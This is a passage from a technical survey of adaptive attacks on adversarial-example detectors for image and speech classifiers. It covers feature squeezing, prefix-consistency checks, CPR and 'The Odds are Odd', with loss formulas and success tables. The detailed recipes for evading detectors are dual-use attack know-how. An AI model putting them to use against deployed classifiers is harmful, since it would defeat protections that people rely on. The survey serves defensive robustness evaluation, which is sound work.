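Bryniarski and colleagues used these methods against four published detectors that nobody had yet broken.

The honeypot defense plants weaknesses in the classifier. During training, the defender adds small square patterns that push the network towards particular labels, and records the average internal activity that each pattern causes. An attack that follows the gradient tends to find these patterns, so the defense rejects an input if its internal activity is too similar to one of the recorded averages. A simple one-step attack on the classifier cut its accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector separated attacked from clean images with an area under the ROC curve of 0.994, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. An attacker who includes the similarity score in the search can look for a perturbation that avoids the planted patterns.

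Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise attacks from the activity in some of the classifier's layers. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier that first applies a wavelet transform to the image. The fourth detector uses a method from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, to look for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels. Bryniarski and colleagues tested it on ImageNet and the other three on CIFAR-10.

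The next table gives targeted success rates (SR@N) with L∞ budgets on a 0–1 scale. The defenders' figures come from their own evaluations.

| Defense | Defenders' figure | Orthogonal, SR@5 at 0.01 | Selective, SR@5 at 0.01 | Orthogonal, SR@50 at 0.031 | Selective, SR@50 at 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 92% | 62.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 71.8% | 86.5% |
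| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 98.4% | 88.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 62% | not run |

At the larger budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), every attack tested had a success rate of at least 99.6% at a 5% false-positive rate (SR@5). Against the honeypot defense, SR@5 had already risen from 2% to 100% at the smaller budget.

Neither method is always better. Orthogonal descent was stronger against the honeypot and Sensitivity Inconsistency defenses, but against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget it succeeded less than half as often as selective descent. Running only orthogonal descent would have made that defense look much stronger than it was. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their attack blindly to new defenses.

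The evidence is strongest for the first two defenses, whose designers confirmed that the adversarial examples worked. It is weaker for the steganalysis detector because Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote it and replaced its final classifier, which had no usable gradient, with a small neural network. Their result shows that the pixel statistics do not reliably reveal an attack, but the original classifier might have performed differently.

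### Detectors trained against adaptive attackers

Defenders can respond by training the detector on attacks designed to evade it. Metzen and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced their detector. For each batch of training images, they attacked the classifier and the current detector together, with σ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The retrained detector was more than 70% accurate for every σ they tested, compared with 50% for guessing.

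The improvement is real but smaller than it sounds. Accuracy was measured on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so a detector that rejects 5% of clean images and has 70% accuracy catches only 45% of the attacks. The attack budget was also only one grey level. Carlini and Wagner attacked the version trained on ordinary adversarial examples, so their result doesn't show how well the retrained version resists attack.

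Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, repeated the idea with stronger attacks. They left the classifiers unchanged and retrained the detectors on examples from orthogonal descent with a budget of 16/255. Before retraining, the detectors detected ordinary PGD attacks perfectly, but the orthogonal and selective attacks averaged an SR@5 of 84% to 99%, depending on the dataset. After retraining, they averaged 0% to 2%.

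These attacks include both conditions. They are untargeted, so any wrong label counts, and they push the detector towards calling the image benign. However, the selective loss as written drops its detector term once the detector predicts "benign", while SR@5 uses a different threshold, which rejects 5% of clean images. An attack that stopped once the detector predicted "benign" could still produce an image that the SR@5 threshold rejects. This probably wasn't a problem before retraining, since most detectors then rated the attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

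More seriously, Lapid and colleagues found that the attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew, with rates of up to 17% among the settings they tried. An image that works within a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the true success rate cannot fall as the budget grows, and the attack must have missed successes at the larger budgets. Lapid and colleagues also report that the attacker's loss levelled off after a few steps and treat this as a sign of robustness, but the loss would also level off if the search had got stuck. The near-zero rates are upper limits on robustness in the sense explained earlier, and probably loose ones.

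### Certified detection with an extra class

A defender can avoid relying on attacks by proving that none exists within the budget. Sheikholeslami and colleagues did this in 2021 for a classifier with one extra class, a, for abstaining. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), which extends the method to several such classes, the network is safe against a wrong class k if

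max(z_y(x′), z_a(x′)) > z_k(x′)

for every allowed x′. If this holds for every wrong class, then no allowed change can get a wrong label accepted. The condition is the exact opposite of the one that an attacker has to meet, so the certificate covers the whole decision rule.

The method can't check every x′ individually, so it uses interval bound propagation, which takes the range of values each pixel could have and computes bounds on each logit, layer by layer. These bounds are wider than the true ranges, so the proof can fail for a safe image. Certification therefore gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound.

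The training loss has three parts:

L_Total = L_Robust + λ₁ · L_Abstain + λ₂ · L_Natural.

The first part is the usual worst-case loss on attacked images, ignoring the abstain class. The middle part is the smaller of the classifier's loss and the detector's loss, so the network only has to give whichever safe answer is easier, the true label or an abstention. The last part is the loss on clean images. Like robust error with detection, the certificate counts rejecting an altered image as harmless, so it does not protect against forced rejection. Tramèr notes that a certified classifier without an extra class can also act as a detector if it rejects whatever it fails to certify.

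### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on detectors usually include an attack that takes the detector into account, but the attacks' objectives differ in how well they match the decision rule.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa et al., 2025) describes a detector based on the observation that an attack often changes a network's internal values sharply at only a few layers. One part of the detector reconstructs earlier layers from the last one and measures the error. Another measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The detector uses a combined score to decide whether to reject the image.

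They ran two kinds of adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With 5% false positives, orthogonal descent left a robust accuracy of 33.7%. They then minimised a weighted sum, −L + λ · score, where L is the classifier's loss for the true label, and used BPDA for the parts of the detector that might block the gradient. This left 20.7% to 23.4%, depending on λ. The older and simpler weighted-sum attack reduced accuracy more, so its figures better estimate the detector's strength. Both attacks' figures are higher than robust accuracy with detection would be, because they leave out images that the classifier mislabels when clean.

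The weighted sum contains the full detector score but not the threshold, so the attack can waste perturbation on evading the detector when an image already passes. The search over λ may also have stopped too soon. Yun and colleagues tried λ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the largest gave the strongest attack at every false-positive rate they report. An evaluator should extend the range when the best setting is at its edge.

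They also measured the angle between the gradient for changing the label and the gradient for lowering the reconstruction part of the score. The gradients pointed in partly opposite directions on 99.8% of the images, with a median cosine of −0.762. At that angle, an orthogonal step keeps about 42% of the progress of a plain gradient step, which may help explain why orthogonal descent did worse.

Two other results from the same paper look much better for the defense but need more testing. When Yun and colleagues combined the detector with an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy under the weighted attack was above 93%. They acknowledge that they have not yet tried random restarts or stronger optimisers. They also ran a gradient-free attack to check whether the defense was merely hiding its gradients, and measured 97.6%. That attack used only the classifier's outputs, so it was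 not optimised to evade the detector and could not show whether the detector's gradients were misleading.

*USAD* (2026) describes a detector that compares a whole batch of inputs with clean data. Its adaptive attack has full access to the classifier and the detector, and maximises the sum of the classifier's losses over the batch minus the detection statistic. This objective includes both goals, but has no weight and no threshold. The loss term grows with the number of images, so unless the detection statistic does too, the loss term will dominate in large batches and the attack will do little to avoid detection. An evaluator could test this by dividing the loss term by the number of images and trying several weights.

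*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts a detector trained for one network to work on another. The paper uses four attacks, from a single gradient step to a 100-step search, and each combines a loss for fooling the classifier with a term that pushes the detector towards the label "clean". This objective covers both fooling the classifier and passing the detector when the detector's cutoff is its ordinary decision between "clean" and "adversarial". If a defender moves the cutoff to get a particular false-positive rate, the evaluator has to target the new cutoff.

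*Learning to Verify*, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, proposes a verifier with a more specific rule. To accept an input, the verifier must give the classifier's label at least a minimum probability, which is set separately for each class. Most of the verifier's strength comes from training against adaptive attacks. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, 53.8% of the examples that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier with this training, compared with 99.8% without it.

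The attack used in that training doesn't fully match the rule. It pushes the classifier towards a wrong class r and the verifier away from the true class y, but it doesn't push the verifier towards r. Suppose the classifier labels two attacked images of cats as dogs. For the first, the verifier gives cat 5%, deer 90% and dog 5%, so its part of the objective is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. For the second, it gives cat 30% and dog 70%, so that part is about 1.2. The first image scores higher, but the defense is far more likely to accept the second. Another term makes the classifier's internal activity resemble its activity on a clean image of a dog, but that term doesn't involve the verifier's output. Replacing the verifier's term with log p_r, where p_r is the probability that the verifier gives to r, would make the attack target what the rule checks. Training on such attacks might also make the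 verifier stronger.

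## Checks that compare predictions on altered copies of an input

An agreement check rejects an input when the model's predictions on it and on altered copies differ too much. It relies on adversarial perturbations being fragile, whereas a trained detector has to learn what an attack looks like.

An attacker who knows about the check can tune the perturbation so that the model gives the same wrong answer on the original and on every altered copy. Each copy adds a condition, but meeting it is an ordinary targeted attack on a network whose input is altered first. A single perturbation can often meet all the conditions.

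### The same wrong answer on every copy

Fix a wrong class t, and let g₀(x′), …, gₙ(x′) be the versions that the model labels, where g₀(x′) is the input itself. Every version gets the label t if m_j, the label margin for t on version j, is positive for every j. An attacker can combine the margins in at least three ways:

- Maximise the worst case, min_j m_j, which has the optimisation drawback described earlier.
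- Minimise a capped sum, Σ_j max(κ − m_j, 0). As with the detector terms in the attack on MagNet, each term stops at zero once its condition is met.
- Maximise the sum of log-probabilities, Σ_j log p_t(g_j(x′)). This is the easiest to write, and the logarithm puts most of the pressure on copies where the target is still unlikely.

The log-probability sum can still rank a failure above a success. If the target class has a probability of 0.60 on both of two versions of an input, the predictions agree and the sum is −1.02. If it has 0.999 on one version and 0.45 on the other, where a different class has 0.55, the predictions disagree but the sum is higher, at −0.80. An evaluator who uses this loss should therefore apply the defense's actual rule to identify successes.

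*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) attacks a defense that compares predictions from different models instead of predictions on altered copies. The defense combines a general digit classifier with 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes, and treats disagreement as a sign of attack. The attack's loss is a plain sum with one term for each classifier that covers the target class. The attack made all of these classifiers give the same wrong answer on every test image, with 81% more distortion than fooling a single network requires.

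An attack can also succeed with a loss that doesn't exactly match the defense. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defense that takes a majority vote of three networks. Their loss used the average of the three networks' probabilities, which they knew did not match the vote because only two networks have to agree. Accuracy still fell to 1.5%. If the attack had failed, the mismatch could have been the reason.

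Many checks compare whole probability vectors and reject the input if the L1 distance between two of them (the sum of the absolute differences) exceeds a threshold τ. This distance ranges from 0 to 2. If the model assigns the target class a probability of at least 1 − q on two versions of the input, the distance between their vectors is at most 2q. An attack therefore always passes the check if the target's probability is at least 1 − τ/2 on every version.

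Some copies also depend on the label. In *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image*, Kiani, Awan and colleagues (2021) use a generative model to redraw parts of the image from the remaining pixels and the label that the classifier returned. If the classifier has mistaken one road sign for another, the redrawn parts look more like the wrong sign and no longer match the original image. Kiani, Awan and colleagues describe fooling the classifier and passing the detector as orthogonal goals. But the choice of target class affects both, because redrawn parts should fit better when the wrong class looks similar to the original image. An attacker therefore has good reason to try every wrong class.

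### When the copies are random

If the defense chooses its alterations at random, the same input may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. The evaluator has to measure how often an attacked input passes across new random draws, and state how many attempts the attacker gets. An input with a 20% chance of passing on each attempt has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

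The attack should average the gradient over several random draws at every step, as in expectation over transformation. Averaging finished adversarial examples is much weaker. Mixup Inference, for example, blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the model's logits. Its original evaluation made several adversarial examples for each image and averaged them, which left accuracy at about 57% on CIFAR-10. When Tramèr and colleagues put the random blending inside every PGD step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defense.

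Another defense, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each attack step cut ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15%. Neither defense rejects inputs, but an agreement check that alters its copies at random also gives the attacker a noisy gradient, so the same averaging should help.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues designed the best-known agreement check for images. It scores an image by the largest L1 distance between the model's probabilities on the original and on any of the simplified, or "squeezed", copies. The defense rejects the image if its score exceeds a threshold, which is set so that at most 5% of clean training images are rejected.

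The threshold is much higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On MNIST, where the copies are a pure black-and-white version and a smoothed one, it is 0.0029. By the calculation above, an attacker is certain to pass if the model gives the target class at least 99.86% on every version. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.1402, so 43% is enough. The CIFAR-10 rule can even accept an image when the model gives its copies a different label. For example, if the original gets 78% dog and 22% cat, and a copy gets 22% dog and 78% cat, the distance is 1.12, which is below the threshold.

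In the original results on CIFAR-10, the check caught nearly all examples from the most refined attacks, but only 21% of those from a crude single-step attack and 55% from its repeated version. Xu and colleagues suspected that squeezing works well against small perturbations but poorly against larger ones, like those the crude attacks make. This would be a weakness, because an attacker can choose to make larger perturbations.

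He et al. attacked an early version of the check, which used a threshold of 0.3076 and compared predictions on the original, a colour-reduced copy and a smoothed copy. They started from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and changed it as follows.

1. Run the model on the original and on the smoothed copy, and give the gradients from both equal weight.
2. Leave the colour-reduced copy out of the gradient, because rounding a pixel value gives no useful gradient.
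3. Compute the full score with all three versions, and keep an image only if the model mislabels it and the score is below the threshold.
4. Repeat from several random starting points and keep the success with the smallest distortion.

The attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST the average L2 distortion was 4.76, compared with 1.38 for an undefended network. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.601, compared with 0.214. The attacked CIFAR-10 images also had a lower, less suspicious average score than the clean originals, 0.168 compared with 0.225.

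One of their measurements shows that such distortions can be larger than necessary. The attack on the colour-reduced CIFAR-10 copy alone found a distortion of 0.945, more than the attack on the whole check found. An image that passes the whole check almost always fools that copy too, so fooling the copy alone cannot take more distortion, and the attack on it must have missed smaller changes.

Xu and colleagues replied by running the attack against their own MNIST network with the much stricter threshold of 0.0029. Its success rate dropped to 68% when any wrong digit counted as a success, and to 44% and 24% for two choices of target. They attributed the drop to the different network and the lower threshold. The threshold is a plausible cause, because it requires far more confident predictions on every copy and they left the attack's other settings unchanged. However, the attack had no limit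 on distortion, so most of its failures probably came from a weak search.

They also argued that unlimited distortion is unrealistic, which is fair, since many of the attacked digits were hard to recognise. When they clipped the finished perturbations to at most 0.3 per pixel, the attack's success rate fell to 1% or less. But a fair test would search for perturbations within that limit instead of clipping them afterwards. The black-and-white copy may still hinder such a search, because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a change of 0.3 cannot push them across the cutoff at 0.5. This protection does not extend to colour photographs.

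Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used a simpler attack. They kept the final thresholds and left the check out of the objective, attacking only the classifier but requiring increasingly large logit leads κ. The table gives their results for untargeted examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Dataset | κ | Success against the check | Average L2 distortion | Average largest change to a value |
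|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.24 |

Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10. When the wrong label has a large lead on the unsqueezed image, squeezing can remove some of that lead without changing the label. A larger lead requires more distortion, but an attack that includes the squeezed copies in its loss should need less, because it can raise the lead on those copies directly. Sharma and Chen also ran a repeated gradient-sign attack, which beat the CIFAR-10 check on every image with changes of at most 0.07, about 18 grey levels out of 255. This is strong evidence against the check on photographs. On MNIST the successful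 changes were far above 0.3, so they don't show whether an attack within that limit would succeed.

Xu and colleagues proposed random squeezing, which draws the cutoff between black and white from a normal distribution around 0.5. This cut the attack's success rates from 68%, 44% and 24% to 17%, 16% and 8%. An attack on the cutoffs 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised the rates to 47%, 35% and 29%, with more distortion. For the hardest target, the 29% against the random cutoff is higher than the original attack's 24% against the fixed one, which is another sign that the original attack missed adversarial examples that existed.

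### Comparing the start of a transcript

Speech recognition allows a different kind of copy. A recogniser turns a recording into text, and an attacker adds quiet noise to make it output a chosen phrase. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, first tried defenses borrowed from images, such as rounding or smoothing the sound values. Their adaptive attacks beat these defenses on at least 90% of recordings. For example, they beat rounding by building the noise from whole multiples of the rounding step, so that rounding left it intact.

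They then based a check on a property of speech itself. Transcribing the first half of a recording should give roughly the first half of the full transcript.

1. Cut off the first part of the recording, for example half of it, and transcribe that part alone.
2. Transcribe the whole recording, and take as many characters or words from the start of the text as the shorter transcript has.
3. Count the edits needed to turn one text into the other, and reject the recording if there are too many.

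In one example, the clean recording gives "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half gives "then good bye said the raps". After the attack, the whole recording gives "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half gives "he goes cancer". The attacker had tuned the noise for the whole recording, and a recogniser uses the sound that follows a word as well as the word itself. With half the recording as the prefix, the detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.93 to 0.94 on two speech datasets. In 2019, *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* described this detector as simple, highly effective and the only one designed specifically for adversarial audio.

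Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the check. One attack altered only the first part of the recording, and succeeded on 2% of the samples. Another attacked the two parts separately and joined them, but the joined recording no longer gave the target phrase. A third used a combined loss:

‖δ‖² + c · ( ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)_k, t_k) ).

Here δ is the added noise, ℓ is the recogniser's loss for a given text, t is the target phrase, and the subscript k marks the first part of the recording or of the phrase. When attacker and defender both used the first half, the area under the curve fell to 0.61 when the check compared words and 0.52 when it compared characters. Both are close to guessing, so this attack largely defeated the fixed check.

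The argument for the defense therefore depended on using a random prefix. When the defender drew the prefix length uniformly between 20% and 80% of the recording, the area under the curve for word comparison was 0.89 against an attack on one prefix length and 0.79 against an attack on three. Yang and colleagues concluded that the random version was robust. However, the attack on three lengths used a half, two thirds and three quarters of the recording, so its loss did not cover prefixes shorter than half, which the defender draws half the time.

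Tramèr and colleagues had a more basic reason for doubt. The attack placed no limit on the noise, yet it did not always fool the detector. An attacker with unlimited noise can drown out the original recording, so some part of the attack had to be wrong. They first suspected the single constant c, which forces the two text losses to share one weight. They also knew that the code for such audio attacks is complicated and hard to debug. They could not confirm where the error was because Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code.

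They wrote the attack again with almost the same loss:

L(x′) = ℓ(x′, t) + ℓ(x′_pre, t_pre).

Here x′_pre is the first part of the altered recording, and t_pre is the start of the target phrase, cut to the length of the recogniser's current output for x′_pre.

Taking t_pre from the fixed phrase t, rather than from the current transcript of the whole recording, keeps the two loss terms from working against each other. At the start of the attack, the whole recording still gives its original text. Suppose that text is "good morning everyone" and the target is "open the front door". A loss that pulls the prefix towards the current transcript will hold it at "good morning" while the other term tries to turn the whole recording into "open the front door", and the prefix has to follow every intermediate transcript. With a fixed phrase, both terms push towards "open the" from the first step, and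 the two transcripts that the check compares agree once both reach their targets.

Targeting a fixed phrase also means the attacker doesn't need a gradient through the comparison of transcripts, because two transcripts that both match the phrase must match each other. Yang and colleagues considered the check hard to attack because that comparison has no gradient.

To handle the random prefix, Tramèr and colleagues required the attack to succeed on the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at once. These lengths covered the defender's range, and in their tests the examples also worked at the lengths in between. Neighbouring prefixes share most of their sound, so the random draw gave the defender far fewer independent tests than it seemed to. Each time the recording was transcribed as the full target phrase and the prefix transcripts matched it exactly, the attack lowered its limit on the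 noise and continued.

The attack succeeded every time against both the recogniser and the detector, so they measured the defense by how much noise it forced the attacker to add. The median largest change to a sound value rose by 12%, from 41 without the defense to 46 with it, on a 16-bit scale of 65,536 values. The single weight was sufficient, so Yang and colleagues' loss was close to correct. The attack differed in how it implemented that loss and which prefixes it covered.

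### Searching for a nearby input with another label

Blurring an image or cutting a recording changes it in a way that the defender fixes in advance. Consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), the defense that Chen and colleagues propose, instead looks for the most damaging copy it can find. It attacks its own input at test time:

1. Label the input x with an ordinary network, usually one trained on attacked images. Call the label ŷ.
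2. Starting from x, run a few steps of PGD to make ŷ as unlikely as possible, without moving any value by more than a small radius ε̃. Call the result T(x).
3. Label T(x). If the label is still ŷ, return it, and otherwise reject x.

In effect, CPR rejects inputs that lie close to a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, it searches for ten steps within a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4 grey levels out of 255. Chen and colleagues chose this radius to match their 5% limit on rejected clean inputs.

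An attacker can no longer stop just past the boundary, because the search would find a point back on the other side, so the altered image has to go at least ε̃ further. Chen and colleagues prove that, with two classes and a perfect search, a classifier that rejects this way has a robust error with detection no higher than the plain network's error at a budget of ε − ε̃. On CIFAR-10 this reduces the attacker's budget from 8/255 to about 6.6/255. The theorem suggests a moderate benefit, though it does not strictly cover ten classes or a ten-step search.

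Chen and colleagues wrote two families of attack, one for each of the searches behind their error curve. To find accepted errors, the main attack takes each wrong class t and maximises

log p_t(x′) + log p_t(T(x′)),

so that the image and the copy found by the search both get the label t. A simpler version drops the second term and just makes the wrong answer as confident as possible.

To force a rejection, the most direct attack takes each class j and maximises

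log p_j(x′) − log p_j(T(x′)),

which favours an image that gets the label j while its copy does not. Another attack only lowers the network's top probability on x′. An image about which the network is unsure tends to lie near a boundary, where the defense's own search will change the label. A third attack lowers the top probability on both x′ and T(x′).

The next table gives the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks under each attack, at budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. In the rows for attacks that seek rejection, every rejection within the full budget counts as an error, and so does any accepted misclassification that the other attacks find.

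| What the attack seeks | What it optimises | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted error | High p_t on x′ | 57.5% | 97.8% |
| Accepted error | High p_t on x′ and T(x′) | 57.4% | 96.1% |
| Rejection | Low top probability on x′ | 44.4% | 50.9% |
| Rejection | Low top probability on x′ and T(x′) | 48.3% | 12.3% |
| Rejection | High p_j on x′, low p_j on T(x′) | 48.5% | 65.8% |

None of the three attacks on this defense is reliable on its own, so an evaluator who ran only one could have overestimated the defense's robustness. The attack whose objective most closely matches a disagreement was the weakest on the first MNIST network, leaving 65.8%, but the strongest on a second MNIST network trained with a related method called TRADES, leaving only 0.4%.

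With all the attacks combined, CPR's robust error with detection on CIFAR-10 was 0.433, compared with 0.500 for a confidence threshold on the same network. CPR also rejected fewer clean images overall, 9.6% instead of 13%. At twice the budget, the error was 0.829 for CPR and 0.895 for the threshold. Counting rejections of changes up to a tenth of the budget as errors did not change CPR's error on CIFAR-10, so the gain does not come from rejecting images that an attacker has barely changed. If every rejection counts as an error, however, the advantage disappears. The 44.4% in the table is lower than the 47.6% the same network gets when it never rejects.

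### How far to trust a search at test time

The defense's designers produced these results, and a defense that runs its own optimisation is unusually hard to attack well. The copy T(x′) is the output of a ten-step search, so Chen and colleagues used BPDA and computed the gradient as if the search left the image unchanged.

This approximation is usually accurate for tiny changes to x′. Each step of the search uses only the signs of a gradient, and a tiny change usually leaves all of them the same. The search then adds the same shift as before, so T(x′) moves exactly as x′ does. But when a sign flips, the shift changes, and an attack that relies on the approximate gradient doesn't account for this because it treats the shift as fixed.

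The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since adding the term for T(x′) lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. The attacker may need only a confident wrong answer, because an image that produces one tends to lie well past the boundary. Alternatively, the term might help more with a better gradient. An evaluator could test this by averaging the gradient over several slightly shifted versions of x′, or by replacing the sign in the search with a smooth function and differentiating through all ten steps.

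CPR also accepts an image whenever its search fails to find another label, even if one exists nearby. An attacker can therefore look for images on which a ten-step search gets stuck. Chen and colleagues found that longer searches brought little improvement, which is mildly reassuring, and networks trained on attacked images usually have gradients that a short search can follow. The check could be much easier to fool on a network without such training.

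A more practical objection is the amount of computation required. For each CIFAR-10 image, CPR needs ten forward and backward passes through the network and two further forward passes, while an ordinary classifier needs one forward pass. The attacker needs even more computation, because every step of an attack that includes T(x′) has to repeat the defense's search. Chen and colleagues used 27,000 attack steps per image, which requires 270,000 inner steps. Attacks this slow tempt evaluators to stop early. Tramèr and colleagues ran only 50 steps against Mixup Inference because of its overhead, and thought that more steps would probably have lowered its accuracy further.

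This affects the comparison with the confidence threshold. An attack on a threshold only has to raise one probability, which gradients do well, so the error of 0.500 is probably close to the true value. The attack on CPR cannot properly differentiate CPR's search, so the true error may be further above 0.433. A stronger attack could therefore narrow CPR's seven-point lead.

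## Tests that reject inputs for being too confident or too fragile

An attacker can beat a confidence threshold, and often an agreement check, by pushing the image further into the wrong class. Some defenses counter this by also rejecting an image if the model's confidence, or the image's distance from a decision boundary, is greater than usual for clean images. Raising the confidence then helps the image pass one test but makes it fail another.

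The standard attacks each produce inputs that are either too fragile or too confident. A minimum-distance attack, such as Carlini and Wagner's at κ = 0, leaves the image right beside the decision boundary, where a little noise often undoes the attack. PGD keeps raising its loss until it stops, so it tends to give the wrong class a far larger lead over the other classes than the top class has on clean images. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a successful attack needs a wrong label that resists noise at least as well as an average clean image's label does, with confidence no higher than that image's.

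Suppose a rule accepts an input only if some score s lies between a and b. The two acceptance margins are s − a and b − s, and the smaller one is largest when s is halfway between the limits. An attack that only maximises s will overshoot b, so the attacker needs a target value for s, which can be taken from the scores of clean images.

In a two-class linear classifier, confidence determines resistance to noise. If one class leads by m, and Gaussian noise changes that lead by a random amount with standard deviation v, the label flips with probability Φ(−m/v), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With v = 2, the label flips 31% of the time when the lead is 1 and about 0.1% of the time when it is 6. The label of an attacked image would flip as often as that of a clean image with the same lead, so neither test could separate the two. In a deep network, two images with the same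 lead can react differently to noise, and several defenses rely on that difference.

### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann built their test in *The Odds are Odd* on the differences between logits. If the network predicts class y, the difference for another class i is

Δ_{y,i}(x) = z_i(x) − z_y(x),

which is negative because y has the largest logit. The defense adds random noise δ to many copies of the image and computes the average change,

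Δ̄_{y,i}(x) = E_δ[ Δ_{y,i}(x + δ) − Δ_{y,i}(x) ].

It rescales this value using its mean and spread on clean images, and rejects the input if the result exceeds a threshold τ_{y,i} for any class i. A large value means noise moves the image back towards class i, which is then probably the true class.

Against 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the test detected 99.1% of attacked images and rejected 0.2% of clean ones. A further step that estimated the true label gave 92.7% accuracy on attacked images, compared with 55.2% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. The detection rate hardly changed between 10 and 1,000 PGD steps, as expected, because the attack's objective did not include the test.

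Tramèr and colleagues split the statistic into two terms:

Δ̄_{y,i}(x) = s₁ + s₂, with s₁ = E_δ[ z_i(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) ] and s₂ = z_y(x) − z_i(x).

The noise term s₁ is high if class i often overtakes y once the defense adds noise. The confidence term s₂ is y's lead without noise. The invented numbers below omit the rescaling and use a threshold of 2.

| Image | Lead without noise, s₂ | Average lead with noise | s₁ | s₁ + s₂ | Outcome |
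|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 9 | −9 | 1 | Accepted |
| Minimum-distance attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4 | 4.1 | Rejected |
| PGD | 40 | 28 | −28 | 12 | Rejected |
| PGD averaged over noise | 45 | 38 | −38 | 7 | Rejected |
| Attack that copies the clean leads | 10 | 9 | −9 | 1 | Accepted |

The fourth row corresponds to the adaptive attack that Roth and colleagues ran themselves. They computed each PGD step from the loss averaged over 100 noisy copies, which is the standard way to attack a randomized defense. Detection fell only to 71.4%, with 4.5% of clean images rejected. Averaging lowers s₁ by making the wrong label survive noise, but the loss still rewards a bigger lead, so s₂ can still grow. They also tried following the gradient through the test itself, but averaging worked better.

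Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. For each class t they picked a clean image x_t and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².

This logit matching gives the attacked image roughly the confidence of a real image of class t. It fooled the classifier every time, and the defense caught only 17% of the attacked images. A more compute-intensive version of the defense, which uses ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. Because it runs more tests, this version needs more lenient thresholds to keep the same false-positive rate.

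The matching loss did not yet account for noise, so the defense could still detect an image through s₁. The next version of the attack averaged this loss over noise, which pulled the logits of noisy copies towards those of x_t as well. Detection fell to 0%, below the rate for clean images, and the classifier still misclassified every image. Averaging over noise was a sound technique, but the earlier attempt had applied it to the wrong objective.

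The match does not have to be exact. If two logit vectors are a distance r apart, the difference between any two logits changes by at most √2 · r. When the top logit of the clean image x_t leads the next by 10, every image whose logits are within a distance of about 7 of x_t's gets the same label. An evaluator should also run the defense on x_t before using it as a target, since the defense rejects a few clean images and those make poor targets.

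### The same attack against retrained detectors

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, arrived independently at nearly the same attack. Instead of copying one image, they averaged the logits of all the validation images that the network assigned to class t, once without noise (h_t) and once with it (h′_t). Their attack minimises

α‖z(x′) − h_t‖ + (1 − α)‖z(x′ + δ) − h′_t‖, with α = 0.25.

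They also strengthened the defense by feeding the clean logits and the average noisy logits into a small neural network, which can learn any pattern in them, not only a drift towards the true class. They then trained further versions on the matching attack. They trained one of these over 25 rounds, each time generating new attacks on the current detector and then training it further.

The table shows how many attacked CIFAR-10 images each detector caught at 8/255 with a 5% false-positive rate. The attack in the last column adds the detector's loss to the matching loss.

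| Detector | Logit-margin attack | The same, averaged over noise | Logit matching | Matching plus detector loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original statistical test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% | not run |
| Network trained on ordinary attacks | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% | not run |
| Network trained on logit matching | not run | not run | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Network retrained for 25 rounds | not run | not run | 83.1% | 2.9% |

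The attacks in the first two columns aimed for a logit lead of 50, the kind of abnormal confidence these detectors can flag. A smaller lead might have done better, so those columns may understate what an attack without matching could achieve.

Retraining made the detector much better at catching the attack it had already seen but hardly helped against one aimed at the new detector. Lapid and colleagues reported near-zero attack success after similar retraining, but the search in their evaluation had probably got stuck. The two studies used different detectors, so the comparison is loose, but a fixed set of logits to copy gives the search a clear target and may make it less likely to get stuck.

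Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but their evidence covers only one ordinarily trained network, one dataset and detectors with two small hidden layers.

### A defense that attacks its own input

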